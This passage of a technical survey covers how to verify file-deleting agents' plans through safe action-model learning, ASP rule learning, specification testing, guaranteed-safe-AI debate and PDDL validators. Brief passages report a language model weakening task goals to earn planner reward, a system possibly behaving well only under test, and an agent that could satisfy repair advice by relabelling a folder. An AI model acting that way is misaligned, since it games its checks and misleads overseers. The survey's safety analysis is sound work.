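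A log may also leave facts out, for example by never recording whether a folder still exists after a deletion. Ordinary SAM would remove gone(a) from the preconditions because it was false before the deletion. It would also learn a `delete` that deletes nothing, because the log never shows the change. The planner could then use delete(a) in a plan that is supposed to keep `a`. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) avoids this with PI-SAM, which applies the rules to a fact only if the log shows it both before and after the action. Until then, gone(a) and its opposite both remain preconditions, so no plan can use `delete`.

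If each reading is missing half the time, independently of the others, a quarter of the before-and-after pairs are complete, and the bound on the number of runs is four times as high. If a fluent never appears in the log, no algorithm can safely learn any action, because any action might depend on that fluent. The second algorithm, EPI-SAM, learns more from an incomplete log. For example, if the state between `copy` and `check` is missing, it can still infer that at least one of the two actions made checked(a) true. It then accepts a plan only if the plan works whichever action did so.

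Errors in the log are worse than gaps. Suppose the disk does block unchecked deletions, but the log wrongly shows checked(f) as false in 1% of cases. One such error is enough for SAM to remove the precondition permanently. After 588 runs with one deletion each, the chance that the precondition is still there is 0.99⁵⁸⁸, or about 0.3%, and it keeps falling with more data. Juba and colleagues expect that SAM could be adapted to random errors if all fluents have the same error rate or the rates are known, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability.

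*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents a method that handles noise by keeping several hypotheses and trying the actions on which they differ most. The method worked on a real robot in two tasks. It suits robots that can retry after a failure, but an agent shouldn't learn by experiment which actions delete files.

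Other extensions of SAM relax the remaining assumptions. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) covers actions with a small number of random outcomes, such as a check that sometimes fails. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers effects that depend on the state. *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) covers several agents acting at once.

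### Learning ASP rules from examples

An algorithm can learn what is permitted from examples that people have labelled as allowed or refused. ILASP and FastLAS learn such rules as answer set programs. They take known background rules, a description of the rules they may consider, and the examples. An example lists facts about a situation, conclusions that should follow and conclusions that should not. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) defines a program as accepting an example if at least one of the program's answer sets for that situation contains all the wanted conclusions and none of the unwanted ones. ILASP also allows negative examples, which no answer set may match.

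Suppose reviewers have decided ten deletion requests. They allowed five for checked folders and four for unchecked temporary folders, and refused one for an unchecked ordinary folder. The learner may use rules with the head `may_delete(F)` and any combination of `folder(F)`, `checked(F)` and `temporary(F)` in the body, with or without `not`. As *LearnAD* (2026) explains, FastLAS scores each candidate program by the number of atoms in its rules plus a penalty for each example it gets wrong. It then chooses the program with the lowest score.

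| Candidate | Atoms | Examples wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| `may_delete(F) :- folder(F).` | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| `may_delete(F) :- checked(F).` `may_delete(F) :- temporary(F).` | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

FastLAS returns the two sensible rules when the penalty is 10, but when it is 1, FastLAS returns the rule that allows every deletion. This is because treating the only refusal as noise adds less to the score it minimizes than two extra atoms would. Penalties let the learner tolerate reviewers' mistakes, but a rare refusal can look exactly like a mistake, so refusals should carry high penalties.

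FastLAS avoids scoring every possible program by first computing a smaller set of rules that is certain to contain an optimal solution. ILASP proposes a program, looks for an example that the program gets wrong, and uses the failure to exclude other programs with the same fault. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026) describes the choice between them as a trade-off between speed and generality. FastLAS can handle tens of thousands of examples and lets users define how it scores programs, while ILASP can also learn recursive rules, choice rules and preferences.

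The guarantee is only that no other program built from the permitted rules has a lower score on the given examples. It does not extend to new cases. For example, none of the ten requests involved a shared folder, yet the learned rules would allow the agent to delete one after a check. SAM forbids anything not known from the log to work, whereas FastLAS applies the shortest adequate rule to everything. A reviewer can at least read the two short rules and notice that shared folders are missing.

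### Facts that come from a neural network

So far the facts have come from a log or a disk that a program can read directly. A robot with a camera, or an agent that works from screenshots, needs a neural network to turn images into facts, and those facts can be wrong.

*NeurASP* (2023) describes a way to pass this uncertainty on to an ASP program. Suppose a network reads the status icon next to each backup. For a, it gives "ok" a probability of 0.9, and for b, 0.8. NeurASP turns the two readings into a choice rule:

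```
1 { status(F,ok); status(F,failed) } 1 :- folder(F).
```

Each answer set picks one status per folder, and its probability is the product of the network's probabilities for those picks.

| Status of a | Status of b | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ok | ok | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| ok | failed | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| failed | ok | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| failed | failed | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of the answer sets that contain it. At least one backup is good with probability 0.98, and both are good with probability 0.72. The same calculation can be used to train the network. In an example from *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026), the program is given only the sum of two handwritten digits, which is 4. Clingo finds the five possible pairs, and training can then raise their total probability without labels for the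 individual digits.

Many robot systems discard the probabilities of facts before planning. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), which uses vision-language models to read the facts, defines a probability for each one but sets it to 0 or 1 in the tested version. A planner or validator then cannot distinguish a doubtful fact from a certain one.

Predicates can also come from a learned system. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes predicates for a robot, and a program selects the set that lets a planner find, with little effort, plans similar to successful demonstrations. This method favors predicates that help the robot reach its goals, so it might leave out one that matters only for safety, such as shared(f).

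Some systems learn the facts and the actions together. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) uses a network to predict states and actions from images, and an optimiser to correct some predictions so that they are consistent with the logic of planning. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports good results even when parts of the images are hidden. Its method gives each predicate its most probable role in an action, as a precondition, an effect or neither. SAM's proof doesn't cover this method, because the most probable set of preconditions may omit a true precondition.

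When a network supplies the facts, a proof that a plan is valid shows that the plan reaches the goal only if the readings it depends on are correct. Suppose delete(a) depends on three readings: that the selected folder is a, that its backup exists and that the check succeeded. If each is 99% reliable and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.99³, or about 97%. With thirty such readings, the probability drops to about 74%. The reliability of the readings must be measured on real images, since a network that reports 99% confidence may be right less often.

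*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that is given correct preconditions, learns to infer the necessary facts from raw input, and blocks actions whose preconditions appear to be false. This substantially reduced violations, but the system can still allow a forbidden action if it infers a fact incorrectly.

Reading the same fact several times can reduce errors. If three independent readings of checked(a) are each 99% reliable, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three come from the same misleading screenshot, they may all be wrong at once, and the error rate stays at 1%. For a file agent, it is better to compare the copy with the original directly, which doesn't require the network.

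## Testing whether the formal description matches the intention and the world

Even perfect readings of the disk don't help if the rules about it are wrong. Suppose that the author of the folder domain, whether a person or a language model, leaves out the precondition of `delete`:

```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?f - folder)
  :effect (gone ?f))
```

This file parses, and for the goal `(gone a)` the planner returns the one-step plan delete(a). It also returns a two-step plan that deletes both folders, although the single backup slot should make this impossible.

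All the later checks pass. The validator finds no precondition to test and accepts the plan. A* with an admissible heuristic correctly establishes that no shorter plan exists for this file. A monitor that reads its preconditions from the same file lets the agent proceed. None of these programs has a bug, but each checks the plan only against the file, which contains the mistake.

### How often a solvable description is the wrong one

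In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) gave language models a correct domain file and an English description of a task, then compared the models' problem files with reference files. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. Gemma 2 27B, the best model after fine-tuning, reached 34.2%. Some files were counted as wrong only because the models had added object types to domains that don't use them, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error.

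*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, still cites these figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. It also rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims. The figures are out of date for current language models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 tasks from the same benchmark, with up to two repairs per task. Opus 4.7 got every task right. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% with a worked example in the prompt. The small gpt-4.1-mini got 27% right without the example and 42% with it.

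However, Planetarium's descriptions come from templates, and its tasks use only basic PDDL. Rosa and colleagues also tried tasks with numbers and durations. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL confirmed, and passed a language model's review. The ranges below cover prompts with and without a worked example.

| Language model | Accepted | Matches the reference file |
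|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The last column measures whether the two files list the same facts and the same quantity to minimise, after any consistent renaming of objects. Different files can describe the same task, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. Without a worked example, Opus 4.7 matched the reference on only 77% of the Planetarium tasks, although all its files had the right meaning. There was no such test of meaning for numbers and durations, so nobody knows how many of those mismatches are real errors. Some surely are, since Rosa and colleagues found missing initial values and missing or wrong optimisation targets.

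Those experiments supplied a correct domain file. If the language model writes that file too, it can leave out a precondition. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to write both files, with the planner's verdict as the only outside feedback. This signal is risky because the model can get its reward by making the task easier. When they trained it on the verdict alone, it produced a solvable description for 39.8% of the tasks, but 35.7% of those descriptions were unfaithful to the original task, most often because the goal had been weakened.

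Their full method also trains the same language model as a judge that predicts the planner's verdict and as an editor that repairs failed files. The method produced a solvable description for 70.8% of tasks and a solvable, faithful one for 66.3%. Zhang and colleagues call the share of solvable descriptions that are unfaithful "drift". The full method's drift was 6.4%, or (70.8 − 66.3) / 70.8, compared with 20.8% for GPT-4o with planner feedback but no special training. Almost half of the full method's remaining faults were in action schemas, like the missing precondition of `delete`.

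It isn't obvious why a judge trained on planner verdicts should favour faithful descriptions. The paper's results without the judge also seem inconsistent, because one table gives 0% success on a disguised version of Blocks World and another gives 13% faithful success. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact values.

Musumeci, Drid and colleagues (2026), in *LAPI(S)2*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both files for 140 tasks from seven competition domains. After repairs, every plan was valid for the generated files, but only 73% ran in a simulator of the correct domain, and only 35% did in the Storage domain. They also report 0% for every system without simulator feedback, including LLM+P, which starts from the correct domain file. This extreme result probably comes from mismatched names or formats rather than misunderstood tasks.

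Some requests have no correct translation. For example, "Delete a unless somebody opened it this month" cannot be expressed in the folder domain, which has no fluent for opening a folder. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom knew no PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain provided. Six language models from 2025 answered correctly in 92% to 96% of cases, but each wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. In our example, a model making this error would probably write `(gone a)` and drop the condition without warning. The models made many more of these errors with an earlier prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

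### Comparing a file with a reference

In Planetarium, two planning tasks are equivalent if a one-to-one renaming of fluents turns one into the other, with the same actions, starting state and goal states. To test this for two problem files with the same domain, Zuo and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Turn the initial state and the goal of each file into graphs, with a node for each object, a node for each fact, and edges from each fact to its objects.
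2. Add to each goal every fact that is true in all reachable goal states.
3. Look for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical.

The second step lets the procedure recognise goals that look different but mean the same thing. In the correct folder domain, only one reachable state contains gone(a), and it also contains copied(a) and checked(a). The goals `(gone a)` and `(and (gone a) (checked a))` therefore expand to the same three facts. Zuo and colleagues prove that the procedure accepts two files exactly when they are equivalent. But the second step needs special code for each domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote it for only three.

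The third step is unsuitable for an agent that works on real files. If the language model writes `(gone b)` instead of `(gone a)`, the procedure accepts the wrong folder, because a and b play the same role in the initial state and swapping their names turns one description into the other. Allowing names to be swapped is sensible in a benchmark where block names are arbitrary, but the comparison must keep names fixed when they refer to real folders.

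Planetarium compares only problem files, so it also can't detect the missing precondition. Zuo and colleagues mention earlier tools that compare domain files, including D-VAL (2021) and an ASP-based method (2023). All these comparisons need a reference file, and someone who already has one rarely needs a new description. They are therefore best for measuring how well a language model translates, or for confirming that a rewritten domain file means the same as the original.

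### Plans and goals with known answers

People can write tests without writing a reference file. They need to know some plans that should work, some that should not, and some goals that should be impossible. The table shows how four such tests fare against six faults in the folder task:

- **Good plan:** copy(a), check(a), delete(a) must be valid and reach the goal.
- **Bad plan:** delete(a) alone must be invalid.
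- **Impossible goal:** no plan may delete both folders.
- **Property:** no plan may lead to a state with gone(f) but without checked(f).

| Fault | Good plan | Bad plan | Impossible goal | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete` has no precondition | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `copy` leaves the slot free | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| `check` has no precondition | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
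| `delete` also requires a free slot | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The goal is `(gone b)` | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The real check compares only file names | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The good plan exposes descriptions that are too strict or have the wrong goal, while the other tests expose descriptions that are too loose. The impossible goal catches the most of these, because the planner searches for any way around the rules, whereas a bad plan tests only one. More bad plans would help. For example, the plan `check(a), delete(a)` would catch the missing precondition of `check`. The author of the impossible goal must understand why it is impossible, and the planner must prove that no plan exists.

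A validator can check the good and bad plans in a fraction of a second, so it makes sense to keep them and rerun them after every change to the domain file. If someone adds the `wipe` action from the earlier section and forgets its precondition, testing the impossible goal will reveal that mistake too.

### Properties that must always hold

To test a property, we can ask the planner to violate it:

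```
(:goal (and (gone a) (not (checked a))))
```

With the correct domain file, the planner reports that no plan exists, which proves that the agent can never reach such a state from this starting state. With the faulty file, it returns delete(a) as a counterexample. In ASP, two lines replace the goal constraint:

```
violation :- holds(gone(F),T), not holds(checked(F),T).
:- not violation.
```

Any answer set now describes a course of events that breaks the rule. A solver rules out violations only up to the horizon, but for a small task we can calculate a long enough horizon. The folder task has 128 conceivable states, so 127 steps are always enough, because a shortest route never visits a state twice.

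The proof covers only two folders and one starting state, so it doesn't extend to ten folders or to a disk where `a` was already gone at the start. It also covers only the properties somebody thought of. The property in the table doesn't catch the fault in `check`, because a check without a copy still makes `checked(a)` true. Adding the property that `gone(f)` requires `copied(f)` would catch it.

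Some checks need no knowledge of the intended behaviour. Musumeci and colleagues look for actions that can never occur and preconditions that nothing can make true, both signs that a description is too strict. A fluent that no precondition or goal requires is a useful sign that a description is too loose. In the faulty file, checked(f) is such a fluent, so the action `check` has no purpose, and a warning about it would lead to the missing line. Another clue is the number of reachable states, which rises from 7 to 20 when `delete` loses its precondition.

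### Reading the description back in English

Most people who could spot a missing safety rule can't read PDDL, so it helps to translate the file back into English. A fixed template would describe the faulty action like this: "Delete f. Requires: nothing. Result: f is gone." This makes the mistake hard to overlook. If a language model writes the explanation instead, the explanation may describe the agent deleting a folder after checking its copy, because the names suggest this and such an agent would normally do it. A template is therefore safer. Templates are also available for some domains. Rosa and colleagues used ready-made phrases from the benchmark AutoPlanBench to turn problem files into English.

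*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests favouring learned descriptions of the world that a program can convert into natural language and back with little error. This makes a description easier to inspect, but a description can be converted accurately in both directions and still be wrong. For example, a faulty file might be translated as "the agent can delete any folder at any time" and then back into the same faulty file. Somebody who knows what the agent is supposed to do has to read the English translation to catch the mistake.

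For the folder agent, the right reader is someone who runs backups, who would ask whether the check opens the files, whether the copy is on the same disk as the original, and what happens if somebody edits the folder after the check. These questions can uncover the fault in the last row of the table, which no test of the PDDL files can catch. Because a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one, the reader should also get a specific question, such as "What would stop the agent from deleting `a` right now?"

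A language model, at least a small one, is a weak substitute for this reader. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files that their critic had judged. The critic was right about 13, accepting 9 faithful files and rejecting 4 unfaithful ones. It wrongly rejected 8 faithful files and accepted 3 unfaithful ones. These numbers are not error rates, because the files were chosen to cover different kinds of task. False rejections also cause damage, because the repair loop then changes a faithful file. In one set of tasks, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% during repair.

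### Proving that an ASP program meets a specification

A solver tests an ASP program for particular folders and a particular horizon. *Verifying Tight Logic Programs with anthem and vampire* (Fandinno, Lifschitz, Lühne and Schaub, 2020) describes anthem, a tool that can help prove a statement for all inputs at once. Anthem translates the program into first-order formulas, and the theorem prover Vampire then tries to prove that they agree with a specification a person has written in the same logic.

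The two rules that FastLAS learned in the previous section, which allow the agent to delete checked folders and temporary folders, together become one formula:

∀F (may_delete(F) ↔ checked(F) ∨ temporary(F))

The rules themselves give only the direction from right to left. The other direction holds because every fact in an answer set needs a rule that supports it. Suppose the company's policy forbids deleting shared folders:

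∀F (shared(F) → ¬may_delete(F))

Vampire can't prove this from the first formula, because a shared folder may have a checked copy. Testing the rules on the examples that FastLAS learned from would not have revealed the problem. If we add the condition `not shared(F)` to both rules, the proof succeeds and holds for any number of folders.

The translation is exact only for programs without circular dependencies, so it fails for the rule `p :- p`. The inertia rule in the folder program also derives `holds` from `holds`, but always from the previous time step, so no fact can support itself. Fandinno, Lifschitz and Temple later proved that the method also works for programs of this kind, which they call locally tight. It still does not cover the login service and user directory that depend on each other.

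A failed proof is hard to interpret because the program may be wrong or the theorem prover, Vampire, may have run out of time. A successful proof shows that the program meets the specification, but someone still has to check that the specification matches the intention. This is progress if the specification is shorter than the program or if a different person wrote it. But if the policy doesn't cover shared folders, the specification probably won't either.

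### Checking English plans with temporal logic

Many agents have no planning model, only a plan in English. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model translate the task and the plan into input for NuSMV, a model checker, which tests whether every possible run of a formally described system satisfies a given formula. Facts become true-or-false variables, and preconditions become conditions on when those variables may change. An extra variable, `stage`, keeps the actions in the plan's order. The goal becomes a formula of linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. For the folder task, the formula would be F gone_a, meaning that gone(a) is true at some point.

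They tested this on valid and invalid plans from PlanBench and compared it with simply asking the language model whether the plan was valid.

| Language model | Method | Correct verdicts | No verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Through NuSMV | 52.1% | 34.6% | 16 s |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 80.4% | 0% | 8 s |
| GPT-5 | Through NuSMV | 95.9% | 6.9% | 47 s |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 99.6% | 0% | 15 s |

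The share of correct verdicts excludes the cases where NuSMV gave no verdict. If we count those as failures, GPT-5 with NuSMV was right about 89% of the time. For both language models, the formal step made the answers slower and less accurate.

NuSMV is probably not at fault, since it checks whatever description it receives. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's descriptions passed even though they didn't fully reflect the plan's intent. If GPT-5 left out the condition on deletion, NuSMV would confirm that delete(a) reaches the goal. People can inspect the formal description, but this helps little if the language model writes a new one for every plan. It would be better to translate the rules of the domain once, test them with the methods above, and check every later plan against them.

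### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The check that compares only file names is one example of a more general problem. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in critical roles to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the folder agent, these would be the domain file, the rule about checking copies, and a validator.

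They argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee, because testers may miss the inputs that matter. Despite months of evaluation before ChatGPT's release, users got around its safety measures within a day. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only there. They cite bridges as a precedent for the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports using models, but a bridge engineer's calculation is an estimate with a safety margin, not a proof about the real bridge.

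Critics reply that a proof concerns symbols, and that nobody can write an adequate model of the most dangerous parts of the physical and social world. One proposed use of formal verification is to prevent DNA synthesis machines from making dangerous sequences. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that predicting harm from a sequence would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

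Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, answered this in a comment on Nora Ammann's *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai* (2025). A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences and the machine would refuse all others, so it wouldn't need to predict harm. This is a good answer for that case because the machine only has to check a list instead of answering a question about biology. Similarly, the folder agent could delete only folders that a person has listed. But the board still has to know which sequences are safe, and the machine can't be used for new ones until the board approves them.

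Ammann makes the more general point that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof based on it holds for every temperature below 50 degrees. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each.

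The folder task shows both the benefit and the drawback of this idea. If the model allows anyone to edit a folder at any moment, no plan can guarantee that the copy is up to date at deletion, because an edit may come just after the check. The failed proof reveals a real danger, and an action that locks the folder before copying it would remove that danger. But if the model also allows for an administrator who can break any lock, no plan is safe and the agent can do nothing. A commenter under Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and another asked what one would look like for human psychology. They are clearly feasible for software with documented behaviour, but neither the paper nor the reply provides one for an AI system that talks to people.

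Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough world models must be possible, since an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. This doesn't quite follow, because a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

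They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. The guarantee can then account for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the folder agent, the value of ε would have to come from tests. Suppose someone restores 300 randomly chosen backups that passed the check, and all 300 work. This supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%. If the agent then deletes 100 folders, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance that all the backups work. Raising this to 99% would take about 30,000 successful trials. Replacing the check with one that compares every byte of the copy with the original takes much less work. People then have to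 assume only that a short program is correct, and they can read its code. Trial restores still help find what the program's author overlooked.

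## Checking and explaining a plan

A validator needs only a finished plan and the planning model. If the actions have no durations, it works like this:

1. Read the domain file, the problem file and the plan. Reject the plan if it contains an undeclared action or object, or an object of the wrong type.
2. Set the current state s to the starting state.
3. Test each precondition of the next action in s. If one is false, stop and report the step and the missing fact.
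4. Otherwise remove from s what the action makes false, add what it makes true, and go back to step 3 until no actions remain.
5. Accept the plan if every goal fluent is in s. Otherwise report the missing ones.

Here are the runs for two plans with the same three actions and the goal gone(a):

| Plan | Action | State before it | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | copy(a) | {free} | free | True |
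| A | check(a) | {copied(a)} | copied(a) | True |
| A | delete(a) | {copied(a), checked(a)} | checked(a) | True, and the goal holds afterwards |
| B | copy(a) | {free} | free | True |
| B | delete(a) | {copied(a)} | checked(a) | False: rejected at step 2, checked(a) is missing |

The validator stops before reaching plan B's last action, check(a). If it ignored preconditions, plan B would end in the same state as plan A, with `a` copied, checked and deleted. A test that looked only at the final state would therefore accept a plan that deletes the folder before checking that the copy works.

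### VAL and INVAL

The standard validator for PDDL is VAL, which was built for the 2002 planning competition and checked several thousand plans there. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes how the tool also gives advice on repairing a rejected plan. The tool breaks the failed precondition into its parts. If the parts are joined by "and", it lists all the false ones. If they are joined by "or", it advises making at least one of them true. For plan B, the advice is to make checked(a) true before step 2.

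The advice lists the conditions that must hold but not the actions that would achieve them. Choosing those actions can be as hard as planning, but Howey and colleagues automate the easy cases, in which the plan already contains a suitable action or only one action could help. Plan B is an easy case because moving check(a) earlier repairs it. If the precondition is "checked or temporary", an agent that repairs its own plans needs more care, because it could also satisfy the advice by marking `a` as temporary in the problem file.

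Patrik Haslum wrote a second validator, *INVAL*, to follow the published definition of PDDL as simply as possible, even though that makes it slower. Its documentation recommends using it alongside VAL. If the two agree, the verdict is more credible, and if they disagree, either one has a bug or the definition of PDDL is ambiguous. INVAL doesn't handle plans with durations.

### Durations and continuous change

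Plans are harder to check when actions take time, because a condition can fail while an action is under way. In *PDDL2.1* (2011; first published in 2003), Maria Fox and Derek Long split each of these actions into an instantaneous start, an instantaneous end, and conditions that must hold in between.

Suppose copying takes ten minutes and the backup drive must stay mounted throughout. A plan starts copy(a) at minute 0 and unmounts the drive at minute 6. The validator lists the moments when something changes (minutes 0, 6 and 10) and applies the changes in order. It also tests whether the drive is mounted halfway between neighbouring moments, at minutes 3 and 8. These two tests are enough because no fluent changes between the listed moments. The drive is mounted at minute 3 but not at minute 8, so the validator rejects the plan.

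Overlapping actions must also not interfere. If two changes happen at the same moment, neither may affect a fluent in the other's precondition, and one may not make a fluent true while the other makes it false. The agent therefore can't start check(a) at exactly minute 10, when the copy ends and copied(a) becomes true.

Numbers that change continuously, such as a battery's charge, are even harder to check. If the change is linear, the validator can test a condition at both ends of the interval. Howey and colleagues show that this isn't enough for the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 with t between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL has to find the points where such a function crosses zero. It did this for plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, where activities that were harmless separately could together drain the battery below its minimum.

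The simulator in *PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) avoids this mathematics by advancing in fixed time steps, which are one unit long by default. It can miss a violation that begins and ends between two steps, so the user should try a shorter step before trusting the result.

### Where validators can disagree

Some disagreements come from the language itself. Since check(a) can't start at the exact moment the copy ends, the plan must leave a gap, and validators differ on how long it must be. VAL takes a minimum gap as a setting. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, built a validator that accepts any gap above zero. If the check starts 0.001 minutes after the copy ends and VAL's minimum is 0.01 minutes, VAL rejects the plan and the other validator accepts it. Abdulaziz and Koller count this against VAL, but the stricter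 reading may be better for an agent because real programs can't time their actions with unlimited precision.

Planners also depart from the official definition in how they handle simultaneous events. Suppose copying requires a lock on the folder throughout, and the lock may exist only while a copy is running. Neither action can start first, but under the official definition both can start at the same instant. In *Over All, PDDL Semantics is Simultaneously Simple and Hard to Get Right*, Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2026) tested seven planners on tasks built this way. Every planner failed on at least one kind of task, by wrongly reporting that no plan exists, running without end or crashing. Gigante and colleagues found a search method that handles these tasks with little extra work on most benchmarks. They take no position on whether PDDL should allow such tasks. Designers of software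 agents have good reason to avoid them, because one of the two programs will always start slightly before the other.

Types also cause trouble. PDDL lets an author declare x as `(either folder link)`, and it isn't obvious whether x can then fill a parameter that must be a folder. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, cautiously disallowed this because x might be a link. They left out types with several supertypes, since existing validators seem to interpret these differently.

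### Proving the validator correct

Validators also have ordinary bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse two different facts, apparently because it ran their names together. It treated P(OA, OB) as true when only P(O, AOB) was. In the same way, VAL could mistake a backup of folder `ab` on disk `c` for a backup of folder `a` on disk `bc`, and the agent would delete `a` without a copy. VAL also rejected some valid plans and crashed on 111 benchmark tasks, and INVAL ran forever on some domains with circular type declarations. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs, so they may be fixed in current versions. Apart from the crashes, none of these bugs had shown up on the competition benchmarks.

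Their remedy was a validator with a mathematical proof of correctness. They wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and a small core, the kernel, checks every step of each proof. They began with a definition of a valid plan that is easy to read but that no computer can run directly. They then replaced its parts with efficient algorithms, proving each time that the meaning stayed the same. Finally, Isabelle generated an executable program in the language Standard ML. The main theorem is:

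check_plan(P, π) succeeds ⇔ P is well-formed and π is a valid plan for P

Read from left to right, the theorem rules out accepting an invalid plan. In the other direction, it rules out rejecting a valid plan for a well-formed task. People who use the validator don't have to read its algorithms, but they still have to trust several things:

| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The definition of a valid plan | It differs from what PDDL authors mean |
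| Isabelle's kernel | It accepts a false proof |
| The parser and the command line | They misread the files or misreport the result |
| The code generator, the compiler and the computer | The running program differs from the proved one |

The definition is short enough to inspect, at 50 lines compared with 163 for the corresponding part of INVAL and 224 for VAL. Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved that it agrees with Lifschitz's 1987 account of STRIPS.

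The parser is less trustworthy because it has not been proved correct. If it dropped the precondition of `delete`, the theorem would still be true, but for the wrong task. Running VAL as well is an easy precaution, since VAL has its own parser and is unlikely to make the same mistake.

Proving the validator correct does not slow it down much. In 25 of 27 benchmark domains, the verified validator checked every plan in 0.35 seconds or less. Its slowest check took 5.0 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for VAL and 51 seconds for INVAL.

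This validator supports types, "or", "not" and action costs, but no durations. Abdulaziz and Koller added durations, using exact fractions for times. On plans from two planners for the 2014 competition domains, their validator always agreed with VAL and never took more than a second. It doesn't cover numerical fluents, so checking a plan like the one for Beagle 2 still depends on unverified software.

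*AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020), a collection of proofs, also contains a verified checker for Fast Downward's internal format. A check in that format covers the search but not the translation from PDDL, so an agent's plan should be checked against the original PDDL files.

All these validators check plans, but none checks a claim that no plan exists. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is its own certificate, whereas a certificate that no plan exists can be exponentially long.

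### Checking an answer set

A checking program can verify a claimed answer set S directly from the definition. It tests whether S equals the smallest set that satisfies the reduct of the ground program, and then whether S satisfies the constraints. Because S is given, it doesn't have to guess any atoms.

In the folder program, the choice rule contributes exactly the actions in S to the reduct, as facts. (The checker must also confirm that S has at most one action per step.) For copy(a), check(a), delete(a), the other rules then derive the four states, the result equals S, and no constraint applies. For copy(a), delete(a), check(a), the derivation also succeeds, but this constraint applies with F = a and T = 2:

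```
:- occurs(delete(F),T), not holds(checked(F),T-1).
```

The checker can report the same step and missing fact as a PDDL validator.

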